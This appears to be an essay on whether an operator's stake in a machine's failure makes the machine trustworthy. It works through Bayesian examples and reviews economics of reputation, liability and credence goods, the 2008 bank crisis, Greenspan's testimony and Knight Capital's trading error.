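The passenger can't go straight from "the operator would suffer if this machine failed" to "this machine is safe". She also has to assume several other things. In full, the inference needs these premises:

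1. The operator loses something if the machine fails.
2. The operator can tell a safe machine from an unsafe one.
3. The operator acts on what it learns.
4. The operator can withdraw the machine.
5. What the operator stands to lose is comparable in scale to what the passenger stands to lose.

People who appeal to an operator's stake usually mention only the first premise, but the others can fail even when the first is obviously true. An engineer may discover a fault and fail to convince the manager who decides whether to ship. An operator may also be unable to withdraw a machine because it has nothing to put in its place. After the JetBlue incident, most airlines could go back to an earlier version of the flight software, but a hospital that had replaced its radiologists with a machine would find it much harder to switch the machine off. Withdrawing a machine also doesn't help the people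 it has already harmed, and the harm to them can exceed everything the operator has to lose.

A bigger stake brings the operator's possible loss closer to the passenger's. It also gives the operator a reason to listen to its engineers, keep a backup, and learn to tell safe machines from unsafe ones. But wanting to tell them apart doesn't guarantee that anyone can, and the inference from the operator's stake to the machine's reliability depends heavily on whether they can.

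### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises work together. Suppose a machine is either safe and always works, or unsafe and always fails. Before anyone examines it, everyone agrees that it has a 0.8 chance of being safe. The operator gains 1 from deploying a machine that works and loses 3 from deploying one that fails.

Let p be the operator's confidence that the machine is safe, G its gain and L its loss. It does better on average by deploying if

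p × G > (1 − p) × L,

which is the same as

p > L / (G + L).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the operator deploys if its confidence exceeds 0.75. The sociologist James Coleman gave this condition in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) for when it is rational to trust someone. It applies both to the operator deciding whether to rely on the machine and to the passenger deciding whether to rely on the operator.

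Coleman's condition describes what a calculating person would do. In *Trust Versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer use research on economic games to argue that people often trust each other because they think they should, and pay less attention to gain and loss than the condition implies. The condition probably describes a company deciding whether to launch a product better than it describes two strangers in a laboratory.

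Now suppose that the operator runs a private check before deciding. A safe machine passes 95% of the time. The passenger never sees the result of the check, only whether the operator deploys the machine. Let u be the chance that an unsafe machine passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a machine is safe, given that it has passed, is

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × u).

The passenger's confidence after seeing the machine deployed depends on u:

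| Chance that an unsafe machine passes | Operator's confidence after a pass | Operator's confidence after a fail | Passenger's confidence after deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.987 | 0.17 | 0.987 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When unsafe machines pass the check 5% or 50% of the time, the operator deploys after a pass but not after a fail. The passenger can therefore infer the result from the operator's decision, even if she knows too little about engineering to understand the check.

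This depends on the operator's stake. If the operator had only 0.1 to lose, then under Coleman's condition it would deploy whenever its confidence was above about 0.09. It would deploy even after a fail, so the passenger would learn nothing from seeing the machine in use. Incentive-based trust can therefore work when the stake is the right size, because whether the operator deploys the machine is then evidence of what it knows.

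In the bottom row, by contrast, safe and unsafe machines are equally likely to pass, so the operator's confidence is 0.8 whatever the result. That is above 0.75, so it always deploys. It does the same with any stake below 4, and the passenger's confidence stays at 0.8. With more than 4 to lose, it never deploys. A large enough stake can therefore protect her by keeping the machine out of use, but no stake makes deployment a sign that the machine is safe.

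The passenger needs an *informative check* from the operator, one that a safe system passes much more often than an unsafe one. The 5% check is highly informative, the 50% check only somewhat, and the 95% check not at all.

The passenger may also need more confidence than the operator. Suppose she gains 1 from using a machine that works, but would lose 999 if it failed. Coleman's condition requires a confidence of 0.999. Even with the best check in the table, deployment raises her confidence only to 0.987, so she should not use the machine. To satisfy her, the operator would need a check that unsafe machines pass less than about 0.4% of the time. But the operator was already willing to deploy at a confidence of 0.75, so it may not think a check that strict is worth its cost.

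It matters whether the operator's stake is comparable to the passenger's. If the operator also had 999 to lose, none of these checks would be enough for it to deploy the machine, and the passenger wouldn't have to make the choice.

### If the operator overrates its own check

A defender could object that the passenger in the example knows how good the operator's check is, but perhaps doesn't need to. If an operator with 999 to lose deploys a machine, the operator must be at least 99.9% confident that the machine is safe. The passenger could adopt that confidence without asking where it came from.

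This argument is good as long as the operator's confidence is justified. But suppose the operator thinks unsafe machines pass its check 5% of the time, when they actually pass 95% of the time. After a machine passes, the operator is 98.7% confident that it is safe. Even with 50 to lose, Coleman's condition requires only about 98% confidence, so the operator deploys the machine. The true chance that it is safe is still 80%. The large stake ensured that the operator was confident before deploying, but had no effect on whether that confidence was justified.

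L104, the flight software in the JetBlue incident, may have been a case like this. It presumably passed its pre-release tests, which evidently didn't reveal its weakness to radiation. Banks and engineers have made similar mistakes with their own money or lives at risk.

An operator with a lot to lose should also be more careful about its checks. Suppose the operator in the example has the 50% check and can buy the 5% check. Unsafe machines that pass make up 10% of all machines with the old check (0.2 × 0.5) and 1% with the new one (0.2 × 0.05). The new check saves the operator its loss in 9% of cases, so the operator should be willing to pay up to 0.27 for it if it has 3 to lose, and twice as much, 0.54, if it has 6 to lose.

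An operator with much to lose will pay for test pilots and second opinions and accept delays, which is an important way in which stakes make machines safer. But if nobody has yet found a test that separates safe machines from unsafe ones, the operator can only fund research, which may take years or fail, or keep the machine out of use.

An operator's stake can signal what the operator already knows about a machine, and it can motivate the operator to learn more, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Passengers will forget this most easily when the operator is sincere, because a company that has spent heavily on testing and sends its own staff out on the machine looks the same from outside whether or not its tests are informative.

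### Chains of trust in science

Scientists face a similar problem with their instruments. A biologist may not know how her microscope's software sharpens an image, but she can rely on it because the engineers who wrote it do. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this arrangement fails for AI.

She starts from Hardwig's claim that scientists have to trust each other, which many philosophers of science accept and which she calls the "necessary trust view". This trust is close to Baier's demanding kind, and only someone who can take responsibility for their work can properly be trusted in this way. An instrument can't take responsibility, so trusting an instrument means trusting the people behind it. On this view, a scientist may use an instrument that is opaque to her as long as someone understands how it works, takes responsibility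 for it and deserves her trust.

According to Koskinen, many AI applications fail this condition because they are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Their developers can't fully grasp how the applications reach their results, so the chain of trust doesn't end with anyone who understands them. She adds that instruments have value judgements built into them. For example, someone has to decide whether it is worse for a medical scanner to miss a tumour or to raise a false alarm. The designer of an ordinary instrument can answer for such a choice, but a model may acquire an equivalent in training that nobody chose.

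Koskinen illustrates the problem with a small printed patch designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, which looks to a human like a psychedelic jumble of colours. When the patch appeared in a photograph, image classifiers labelled the photograph a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. The researchers thought the patch worked because classifiers learn to pick out the most salient item, but the reason isn't entirely clear.

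Her argument is about trust, but the same break affects what an operator's stake can show. When biologists stop buying a microscope that distorts images, they put pressure on an engineer who can fix its software. If they stop buying an essentially opaque model, the pressure may fall on a developer who is as puzzled as they are.

Koskinen discusses Durán and Formanek's view that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Scientists can show this by checking it against known results, testing whether small changes disrupt it, looking at its record and consulting experts. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it replaces trust with reliance and doesn't say who is responsible.

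She also considers Andy Clark's idea that a person and a tool can form a single extended agent, even if the person doesn't continually monitor the tool. This idea might fit how scientists now use AI, but she thinks accepting it would mean giving up the necessary trust view.

Other philosophers think Koskinen exaggerates the problem. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, denies that AI-based science has to conflict with this account of trust. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he argues that developers can be responsible for systems that are opaque to them. He also points out that any conclusion drawn from observation might be wrong, even in science done entirely by humans, so insisting on full transparency from AI may be too demanding. *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. Biologists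 use this neural network's predictions of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins without being able to follow how it arrives at them.

Someone who only wants to know whether a system will work needs somebody in the chain to have good evidence that it does. She can set aside some of this dispute, because she doesn't need anyone she could accuse of betrayal or anyone who understands *everything* about the system, a standard Beisbart found unclear. Biologists can get such evidence about AlphaFold2, even though the network is opaque, by determining a protein's shape in the laboratory and comparing it with the prediction.

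The toaster patch is a much better example for Koskinen. An ordinary set of test photographs contains no such patches, so a classifier could do very well on it and still have the weakness. Researchers found the problem only by setting out to attack the classifier. So a narrower version of her claim seems right, namely that opacity breaks the chain when it leaves nobody with an informative check. That happens in only some uses of AI, and we can't tell which ones from a developer's stake in the outcome.

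### When several operators could deploy the same machine

The worked example had only one operator, but in practice several companies may be considering the same kind of machine, and the passenger sees only the one that somebody decides to deploy. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each member of a group can take a step alone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it is a good idea, somebody will take it more often than would be best, even if they all have good intentions. Everybody's estimate contains some error, and one person who is too optimistic is enough for the step to be taken.

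Suppose five operators consider the same design, each with as much at stake as the single operator had. Each runs an independent 50% check and deploys the machine if the design passes. If the design is unsafe, the chance that it fails all five checks is only 1 in 32, so at least one operator deploys it about 97% of the time. If the design is safe, at least one almost certainly does. A passenger who knows only that somebody has deployed the machine can therefore be just 80.5% confident that it is safe, compared with 88% when there was a single operator. With the 5% check, her confidence falls from 98.7% to about 95%.

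She can learn more if she also sees which operators decided not to deploy. Suppose two operators have the 50% check, and one deploys while the other tests the design and declines. Her confidence should then drop to about 43%. But outsiders rarely know why a company hasn't launched something. It may have found a danger or run out of money.

An operator that knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by asking why its rivals haven't already deployed the machine. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position weigh the group's judgement as well as their own estimate. Competition makes this difficult, since a company that waits may lose the market to one that doesn't.

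Differences in stakes can make the selection worse. In the example with the 50% check, an operator with 0.3 to lose needs a confidence of about 0.23, so it would deploy the machine even if the machine failed the check. If operators differ in both optimism and stakes, the first to deploy is likely to be unusually optimistic or to have unusually little to lose.

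## What makes an operator's stake large enough to matter?

The worked example rests on the assumption that the operator loses something if its machine fails. In practice, a failure mainly hurts the people relying on the machine. The operator loses something only if customers leave, a court makes it pay, or the people who made the decisions are themselves in danger. Each of these threats can be too weak to matter, often because the system is opaque.

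### Losing future customers

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. In their model, managers care only about wealth, not honesty. Buyers can't judge a product's quality before they buy it, but they find out afterwards and tell all the other buyers. A firm that cheats once therefore loses its customers for good, and it can't start again in the same industry under a new name.

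The threat of losing customers isn't enough to keep firms honest. If competition has pushed the price of good work down to its cost, a firm makes nothing extra from honest sales. It then loses nothing when customers leave, so it may as well take the one-time gain from cheating. Buyers who foresee this will pay only for the minimum quality that they can check before buying. To get anything better, they have to pay a premium that the firm would not want to lose, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

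If a firm earns an extra R every year and the interest rate is r, the whole stream of future payments is worth R / r today. The firm does better by staying honest if

R / r > S,

where S is what it would save by cheating once.

Suppose an airline earns an extra $1.5 million a year because passengers think it is careful. At 10% interest, that extra income is worth $15 million today. Skipping a round of software tests would save the airline $10 million. If passengers were certain to find out, the airline would run the tests, because it would otherwise lose $15 million to save $10 million.

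But if passengers would find out only half the time, the expected loss would fall to $7.5 million, and the airline would make more money by skipping the tests. The premium would have to exceed $2 million a year to keep the airline testing, or $10 million if passengers found out only one time in ten. Delay has a similar effect. If passengers were sure to find out, but only after five years, the loss would be worth about $9.3 million today, so the airline would still skip the tests.

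Opacity therefore weakens the penalty that was supposed to make up for it. Passengers rely on the airline's reputation because they can't see how careful it is, but that also makes them less likely to notice when it is careless. Klein and Leffler's main model omits this problem, though they acknowledge in a footnote that if buyers communicated less well, firms would gain more from cheating and the premium would have to be higher.

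The problem is less severe when failures are easy to see. Passengers can't inspect flight software, but they hear about crashes. Even so, most skipped tests don't lead to a crash, and when one does, the crash may look like bad luck.

Reputation protects buyers much less when they buy what economists call a *credence good*, where they can't tell whether they needed it even after receiving it. A patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation may be grateful to the surgeon who recommended it. Fear for a reputation can even make an honest expert's advice worse. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) describes a model by Ely and Välimäki in which bad experts recommend the serious treatment to everyone. Good experts don't want to look like the bad ones, so they have a reason not to recommend that treatment even to clients who need it. As a result, deals that would have benefited both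 sides may not happen.

Klein and Leffler also explain why a firm might spend a lot on an ornate shopfront or on advertising that contains no information about the product. The firm can't recover this money if it loses its reputation, so the spending works like collateral. Customers can see that the firm has something to lose, but not how likely it is to be caught cheating.

The threat of losing customers also fails if everyone knows when the firm will close. The firm would cheat in its last year, when it has no future sales to protect. Buyers would expect this and refuse to pay a premium that year, so the firm would have no reason to be honest the year before either, and so on back to the beginning. Klein and Leffler think a premium can still keep a firm honest if nobody knows the closing date. But a firm that expects to go bankrupt soon has little reason to protect its reputation, and its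 customers may not know it is in trouble.

### Paying for the harm

Liability doesn't depend on repeat business, since someone who is hurt on their only flight with an airline can still sue it. If courts always made operators pay for all the harm they caused, an operator's stake would match its victims' losses, at least where money can make up for them. The fifth premise of the passenger's inference requires this match.

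Such a match is hard to achieve because of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the loss and can't observe the care taken. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a machine repairman. The harder he works, the longer the machine will run on average, but luck also affects when it breaks down. If the owner could watch him, their contract could require a certain amount of effort. Since she sees only how long the machine runs, she has to base his pay on that.

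She could tie the repairman's pay closely to how long the machine runs. But even a careful repairman can have bad luck, so he would want a lot of money to take on that much risk. Under the best contract, he carries some of the risk and works less hard than he would if she could watch him. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the repairman puts in half that effort and the machine lasts half as long on average.

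Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about the repairman's effort, however imperfect, allows a contract that is better for both of them. This is encouraging for people who depend on opaque systems, because maintenance records and surprise visits can provide some evidence of how carefully an operator looks after a machine, even if nobody can inspect its workings. But they don't show whether the operator's methods are any good.

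Wealth also limits liability, because nobody can be made to pay more than he owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when someone can cause more harm than he can pay for. A person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company worth $200 million, with a nuclear plant where a serious accident would do about $1 billion of harm. Suppose a $9 million precaution would reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. This would prevent $40 million of harm on average, so the precaution is well worth buying. But the company can lose only $200 million, so the precaution would reduce its expected payments by just $8 million, and the company will not buy it.

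The company may also build a plant it wouldn't have built if it had to pay for all the harm, because with its loss capped, it can be less confident before deploying anything.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a *negligence* rule than under *strict liability*. The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. If proper care includes the $9 million precaution, buying it frees the company from liability altogether. That saves the company an expected $10 million (5% of $200 million), which is more than the precaution costs.

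The negligence rule works for a well-understood machine because the court knows what proper care is. An expert witness can say which inspection would have revealed the fault. If nobody knows which test would have revealed a fault in an opaque system, a court can hardly blame the operator for not running it. So opacity can also weaken liability, by making negligence harder to prove.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had often treated injurers who are never caught and injurers who can't pay as the same problem. The distinction matters because better accident investigation helps with the first, while more assets help with the second. Each problem also makes the other worse. If the electricity company has an even chance of escaping blame, it will value its $200 million stake at only $100 million, and the precaution saves it only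 $4 million.

Shavell considers several remedies for injurers who can't pay. Courts could hold a parent company liable for what its subsidiary does, which helps if the parent has more money and can control the subsidiary. Governments could require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would shut out some firms that ought to operate. He imagines a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only about $100,000, because an accident is unlikely. If the government required $2 million in assets, a firm that could easily afford $100,000 might not qualify.

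The threat of prison can influence people who have little money to lose. Governments can also regulate safety directly, although Shavell notes that how well this works depends on the regulator's ability to devise good rules. They could also make operators buy insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to weaken the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe that care. Regulators and insurers both need to know something about what makes the system safe, so neither can make up for the operator's ignorance if they share it.

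### An experiment on cheating experts

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compared reputation and liability in a laboratory market with 936 students. In each of 16 rounds, a customer needed either a cheap fix or an expensive one, with equal probability, but didn't know which. A seller posted a price for each fix, and the customer decided whether to trade. If she did, the seller learned which fix she needed, chose which one to provide, and charged one of the two prices.

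A fix was worth 10 points to the customer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. The cheap fix cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one cost 6. If they didn't trade, each received 1.6 points. Without protection for customers, a selfish seller would always provide the cheap fix and charge for the expensive one.

The researchers switched four features of the market on and off, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions:

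- Under *liability*, the seller had to provide a fix that solved the problem.
- Under *verifiability*, the customer could see which fix she had received, so the seller had to charge the price for that fix.
- With *reputation*, customers could recognise sellers and remember their own past dealings with them.
- With *competition*, customers could compare four sellers' prices and choose between them.

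The table shows the results without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved, and undertreatment means giving the cheap fix to a customer who needed the expensive one.

| Protection for customers | Efficiency | Undertreatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 84% | Impossible |
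| Both | 81% | Impossible |

Liability made a very large difference and verifiability made almost none, although the standard theory predicted that either would be enough for full efficiency. Under verifiability, a seller must charge for the fix he provides. In theory, he should then set prices that earn him the same profit on both fixes, so that customers trust him to choose the right one. But about 95% of the price pairs gave a bigger profit on the cheap fix. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave a profit of 4 on the cheap fix and 2 on the expensive one. Sellers could therefore gain by providing the cheap fix to customers who needed the expensive one, while still charging the correct price for what they provided.

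Reputation did little to improve treatment. When customers had no other protection, it raised the share who traded from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%. Customers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half what they would have earned by refusing to trade. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may make customers too trusting.

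They offer a possible explanation that fits the airline calculation. Reputation had a large effect in a similar game by Steffen Huck and colleagues, where buyers always discovered bad quality. In the market for fixes, by contrast, a seller who gave everyone the cheap fix would satisfy the half of his customers who needed nothing more. Those customers could not know that he would have cheated them if they had needed the expensive one.

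Some evidence suggests that reputation helps when customers can verify which treatment they received and choose between sellers. Among customers who could verify their treatment, adding both reputation and competition reduced undertreatment from 60% to 36% and raised efficiency from 16% to 46%, though liability alone achieved much better results.

Some sellers also had motives other than self-interest. Even when customers had no protection and sellers had no reputation to maintain, 27% of sellers provided the right fix in every round. Baier would probably say these were the sellers worth trusting, but customers couldn't tell who they were.

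### What "liability" meant in the experiment

In the experiment, "liability" meant that sellers couldn't choose an inadequate fix, so the results don't show that lawsuits work better than reputation. No seller had to weigh a penalty against the chance of getting caught, and none was too poor to pay one. The 84% figure shows how well a market works when undertreatment is impossible. Real liability comes after the harm, if it comes at all, and Shavell's argument is a reason to think it will often be weaker. Dulleck and colleagues also note that some harms, such as a patient's continuing pain, are very hard to prove in court.

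The sellers also diagnosed every problem perfectly, so they always knew how to help the customer, even when they had no reason to. The experiment therefore can't show whether a bigger stake helps an operator who doesn't understand his own system.

The poor result for verifiability isn't good evidence against direct verification either. Customers could see which fix they had received, but not whether they had needed it, so the experiment included nothing comparable to an informative check on a machine.

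Later versions of the game have kept some of these features. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) moved it online and compared verifiability, liability and no protection, but each pair traded only once, so reputation couldn't matter. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI language models played the buyers and sellers, in some versions for 16 rounds. The sellers again received a perfect diagnosis, and liability still meant that they had to solve the problem, so the experiment didn't test a fault that an operator might miss or a penalty that it might escape.

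Studies of real markets suggest that ordinary reputation and liability still allow plenty of cheating. Dulleck and colleagues cite a field study of car repairs by Henry Schneider, which found mechanics doing unnecessary work, neglecting urgent defects and charging for work they hadn't done. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. One explanation is that surgeons are less willing to recommend needless operations to people who would notice, but doctors may also be healthier than average or less keen on surgery.

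### Sharing the danger

Customers and courts can punish an operator only if they discover what went wrong. Someone who will be on board the aircraft has a reason to be careful even if nobody else would ever find out about a mistake, and being unable to pay damages wouldn't protect him from a crash.

*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) argues that anyone whose actions might harm others should share in the damage. It focuses especially on rare, very large losses, which a good track record can easily hide.

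Suppose a fund manager receives 20% of each year's profits and pays nothing towards losses. He can choose a safe strategy that earns $4 million every year, or a risky one that earns $10 million in nineteen years out of twenty and loses $300 million in the other. The risky strategy loses $5.5 million a year on average, but the manager expects to make $1.9 million a year from it, compared with $0.8 million from the safe one. He also has a 77% chance of getting through his first five years without a loss, in which case his clients will think he is highly skilled.

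If he had to pay 20% of the losses as well, he would expect to lose $1.1 million a year from the risky strategy and would choose the safe one. But his share of the big loss would be $60 million, and if he owned only $10 million, he would still expect to make $1.4 million a year from the risky strategy. This remedy can therefore also fail because of the judgment-proof problem.

Taleb and Sandis's favourite precedent is the law of Hammurabi, from about 3,800 years ago. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was to be put to death. They think a builder will always know more about a house than his client, and can hide a weakness in the foundations where even an inspector will miss it. They would accept a loss of money or reputation instead of death. In a modern example, they say helicopter mechanics should be ready to take random flights on the machines they repair.

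Their argument has an advantage over the case for reputation because it doesn't require anyone to calculate the odds of a rare disaster. They point out that even if neither side can estimate those odds, the person making the decision knows which disasters won't affect him. Making him share the loss takes away his reason to prefer gambles whose losses would fall on others.

Taleb and Sandis go further and claim that no method of managing risk can replace personal exposure when a system is opaque and the people who gain from a decision don't bear its costs. This claim is much too strong. A mechanic who has to fly in the helicopter will tighten a bolt he knows is loose, but he also needs a way to find the cracks he can't see.

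They argue that exposure eventually removes even people who don't know that they are dangerous. Bad drivers crash and stop killing others, and bad forecasters with their own money at risk go bankrupt. In a footnote, they say that exposure works in the short term against people who hide risks, but only in the long term against people who are fooled by luck, by forcing them out.

This is a serious weakness for safety, because the bad driver leaves the road by having the crash everyone wanted to avoid, and he may harm other people in it. The process is also very slow when disasters are rare. A reckless operator with a 1% chance of disaster each year has an 82% chance of still being in business after twenty years, with a spotless record. A passenger who chose it for that record would be relying on a filter that had not yet had time to remove it.

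Taleb and Sandis concede that exposure may not be enough. They cite research by Malmendier and Tate on overconfident chief executives who put a disproportionate amount of their own money into their companies and, as Taleb and Sandis read it, took more risk as a result. Such an executive may have staked so much only because he couldn't see the danger. The same may be true of bankers who own a lot of their own bank's shares.

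## What happened when operators with much to lose ran systems they did not understand?

Before the financial crisis of 2008, the people running America's largest banks had fortunes invested in them. If a large stake were enough to make an operator reliable, those banks should have been well run.

The banks are the best test of this idea because researchers could compare the ones that collapsed with the ones that survived. People study three other well-known cases (a trading firm, a submersible and an airliner) because they ended in disaster, and nobody writes reports about the many well-motivated operators that run opaque systems for years without incident. We therefore can't use these three cases to estimate how often operators with a lot to lose fail. Three disasters among 30 such operators would be a failure rate of 10%, but among 30,000 it would be 0.01%. We can still use the disasters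 to see which premises of the passenger's inference fail in practice. The inference held up better in the US nuclear industry.

### Bank executives with fortunes at stake

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 large US banks. At the end of 2006, the average chief executive held $87.5 million in shares and options in his own bank. A few very large holdings raise that average, but the median was still $35.6 million, and the typical chief executive's holding was worth about eight times his annual pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held more than $900 million.

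Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how much the chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. They then compared the stakes with how the banks' shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for each bank's size, its performance in 2006 and how highly the market valued it. A stake one standard deviation larger (about 4.7 times as large, on the scale they used) went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity, a measure of profit, 10.5 points lower. If bigger stakes had made chief executives more careful, their banks should have done better.

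The estimate was fairly stable. Fahlenbrach and Stulz put the difference in share returns at 10.2 points in their first draft (2009) and reached the same overall conclusion in the published article (2011). The result was also much the same without the investment banks, so it doesn't depend on Bear Stearns and Lehman.

But the evidence that large stakes did *harm* is weaker than it appears from these numbers. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake as the percentage of the bank that its chief executive owned, they found no significant relation with share returns. Large stakes may also have been a result of risk-taking rather than its cause. If a bank gambled successfully until 2006, its high share price would have made its chief executive's stake more valuable just before the gamble went wrong. Allowing for one year's performance removes only part of this problem.

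The safer conclusion is that bigger stakes didn't help. But nearly all the chief executives compared had a lot to lose, so the comparison doesn't show how the banks would have done under people with nothing at stake.

The chief executives don't seem to have seen the crash coming, since more than three-quarters of them reported selling no shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also searched for transactions that would have protected the chief executives against a fall in the share price, and found none. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on his shares, and the median loss was $5.1 million.

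The standard checks gave them no warning either. Regulators required banks to hold capital, which absorbs losses, equal to at least 4% of their risk-adjusted assets. Every bank in the study met that requirement (the lowest ratio was 5.73%), so it couldn't identify the ones in danger, although banks with more capital did fare better in the crisis.

### What the executives had already taken out

Some commentators concluded from these losses that incentives couldn't have caused the crisis, because nobody would deliberately gamble away his own fortune. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, reply that the losses are only part of the story. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman had received from their banks since 2000, in 2009 dollars:

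| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated value of holdings at the start of 2000 | $800 million | $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |

The Bear Stearns team took out about $1.4 billion and the Lehman team about $1 billion, well above the value of what they started with. Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank made its executives pay back any bonuses, even though the profits behind them had largely disappeared.

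Bebchuk and colleagues argue that this gave the executives a reason to improve short-term results even if that meant a larger risk later. Suppose an executive is deciding in 2004 whether his bank should buy a lot of risky mortgages. If the mortgages do well for two years, he gets bigger bonuses and can sell some of his shares at a higher price. If they go bad in 2008, he loses only what he still has invested in the bank. He is in a similar position to Taleb and Sandis's fund manager.

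Past sales are a good reason not to measure an executive's stake by holdings on the day of the crash. But those sales don't reduce what the executive still has to lose. In January 2008 Fuld had about 10.8 million Lehman shares, which had been worth $931 million at their peak. If he had known Lehman would collapse, he would have had a strong reason to prevent it or to sell.

Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, and that they may have taken risks because they failed to recognise them. So the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Pay may have made risky decisions more attractive in the years before the crisis, and the executives probably kept so many shares until the end because they didn't see the collapse coming.

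### Shareholders' losses and everyone else's

Even a chief executive whose interests perfectly matched his shareholders' would have had too little reason to protect the public. Shareholders' own money, not counting intangible assets such as goodwill, averaged only 6.7% of these banks' assets. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $6.70 from shareholders and $93.30 of borrowing. If the assets lose $20 in value, shareholders lose $6.70, and lenders, deposit insurers or taxpayers bear the other $13.30. But shareholders keep nearly all of a $20 gain.

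This is the same problem as with Shavell's electricity company, which couldn't lose more than it owned. Fahlenbrach and Stulz discuss earlier research suggesting that tying bankers' pay more closely to their shareholders' fortunes could make the financial system less stable. Of the 98 banks they first considered, 54 received money from the US government's rescue programme. So the operators' possible losses were nowhere near comparable to everyone else's, even though the executives' personal losses were large.

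### What Greenspan got wrong

Few people had relied on bankers' self-interest as publicly as Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, until 2006. On 23 October 2008, he told a House committee that those who had counted on lenders to protect their own shareholders, "myself especially", were in "a state of shocked disbelief", according to the U.S. Congress record of the hearing. He said he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their shareholders, and that he had found "a flaw" in his model of how the world works.

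His view had rested on bankers' knowledge as well as their incentives. In his experience, a bank's loan officers knew far more about its risks and borrowers than even the best regulators at the Federal Reserve. That may well have been true, but in 2008 the gap between what bankers and regulators knew mattered less than what neither group understood.

Greenspan gave two explanations for what went wrong. First, banks had fed their risk models mostly with data from the previous two decades, a period he called one of "euphoria". He thought that if the data had included periods of stress, regulators would have required banks to hold much more capital. Second, many firms believed they could package and sell mortgages so quickly that their shareholders' money was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check whether borrowers could repay. He therefore recommended making firms keep a meaningful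 part of the mortgage securities they issued.

That would give firms a reason to look at the mortgages, but it wouldn't improve a model whose data included no bad housing market. A lack of stakes probably doesn't explain everything, either. A firm that had really sold all its mortgage risk wouldn't have lost much when the mortgages went bad, so some of these firms must have been wrong about how much risk they still carried.

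### A trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes

A national fall in house prices is hard to predict, but the software mistake that nearly destroyed Knight Capital was much easier to find, because the firm's staff could have read and tested the software. Knight was a broker whose trading made up about 10% of trading in US-listed shares.

According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013), Knight used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

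In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same on-switch. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the switch turned on. Seven servers ran the new code, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after the market had filled the customers' orders.

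In 45 minutes, Knight Capital mistakenly turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Before the market opened that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

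Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But Knight itself bore a very large loss, so it wasn't mainly risking other people's money.

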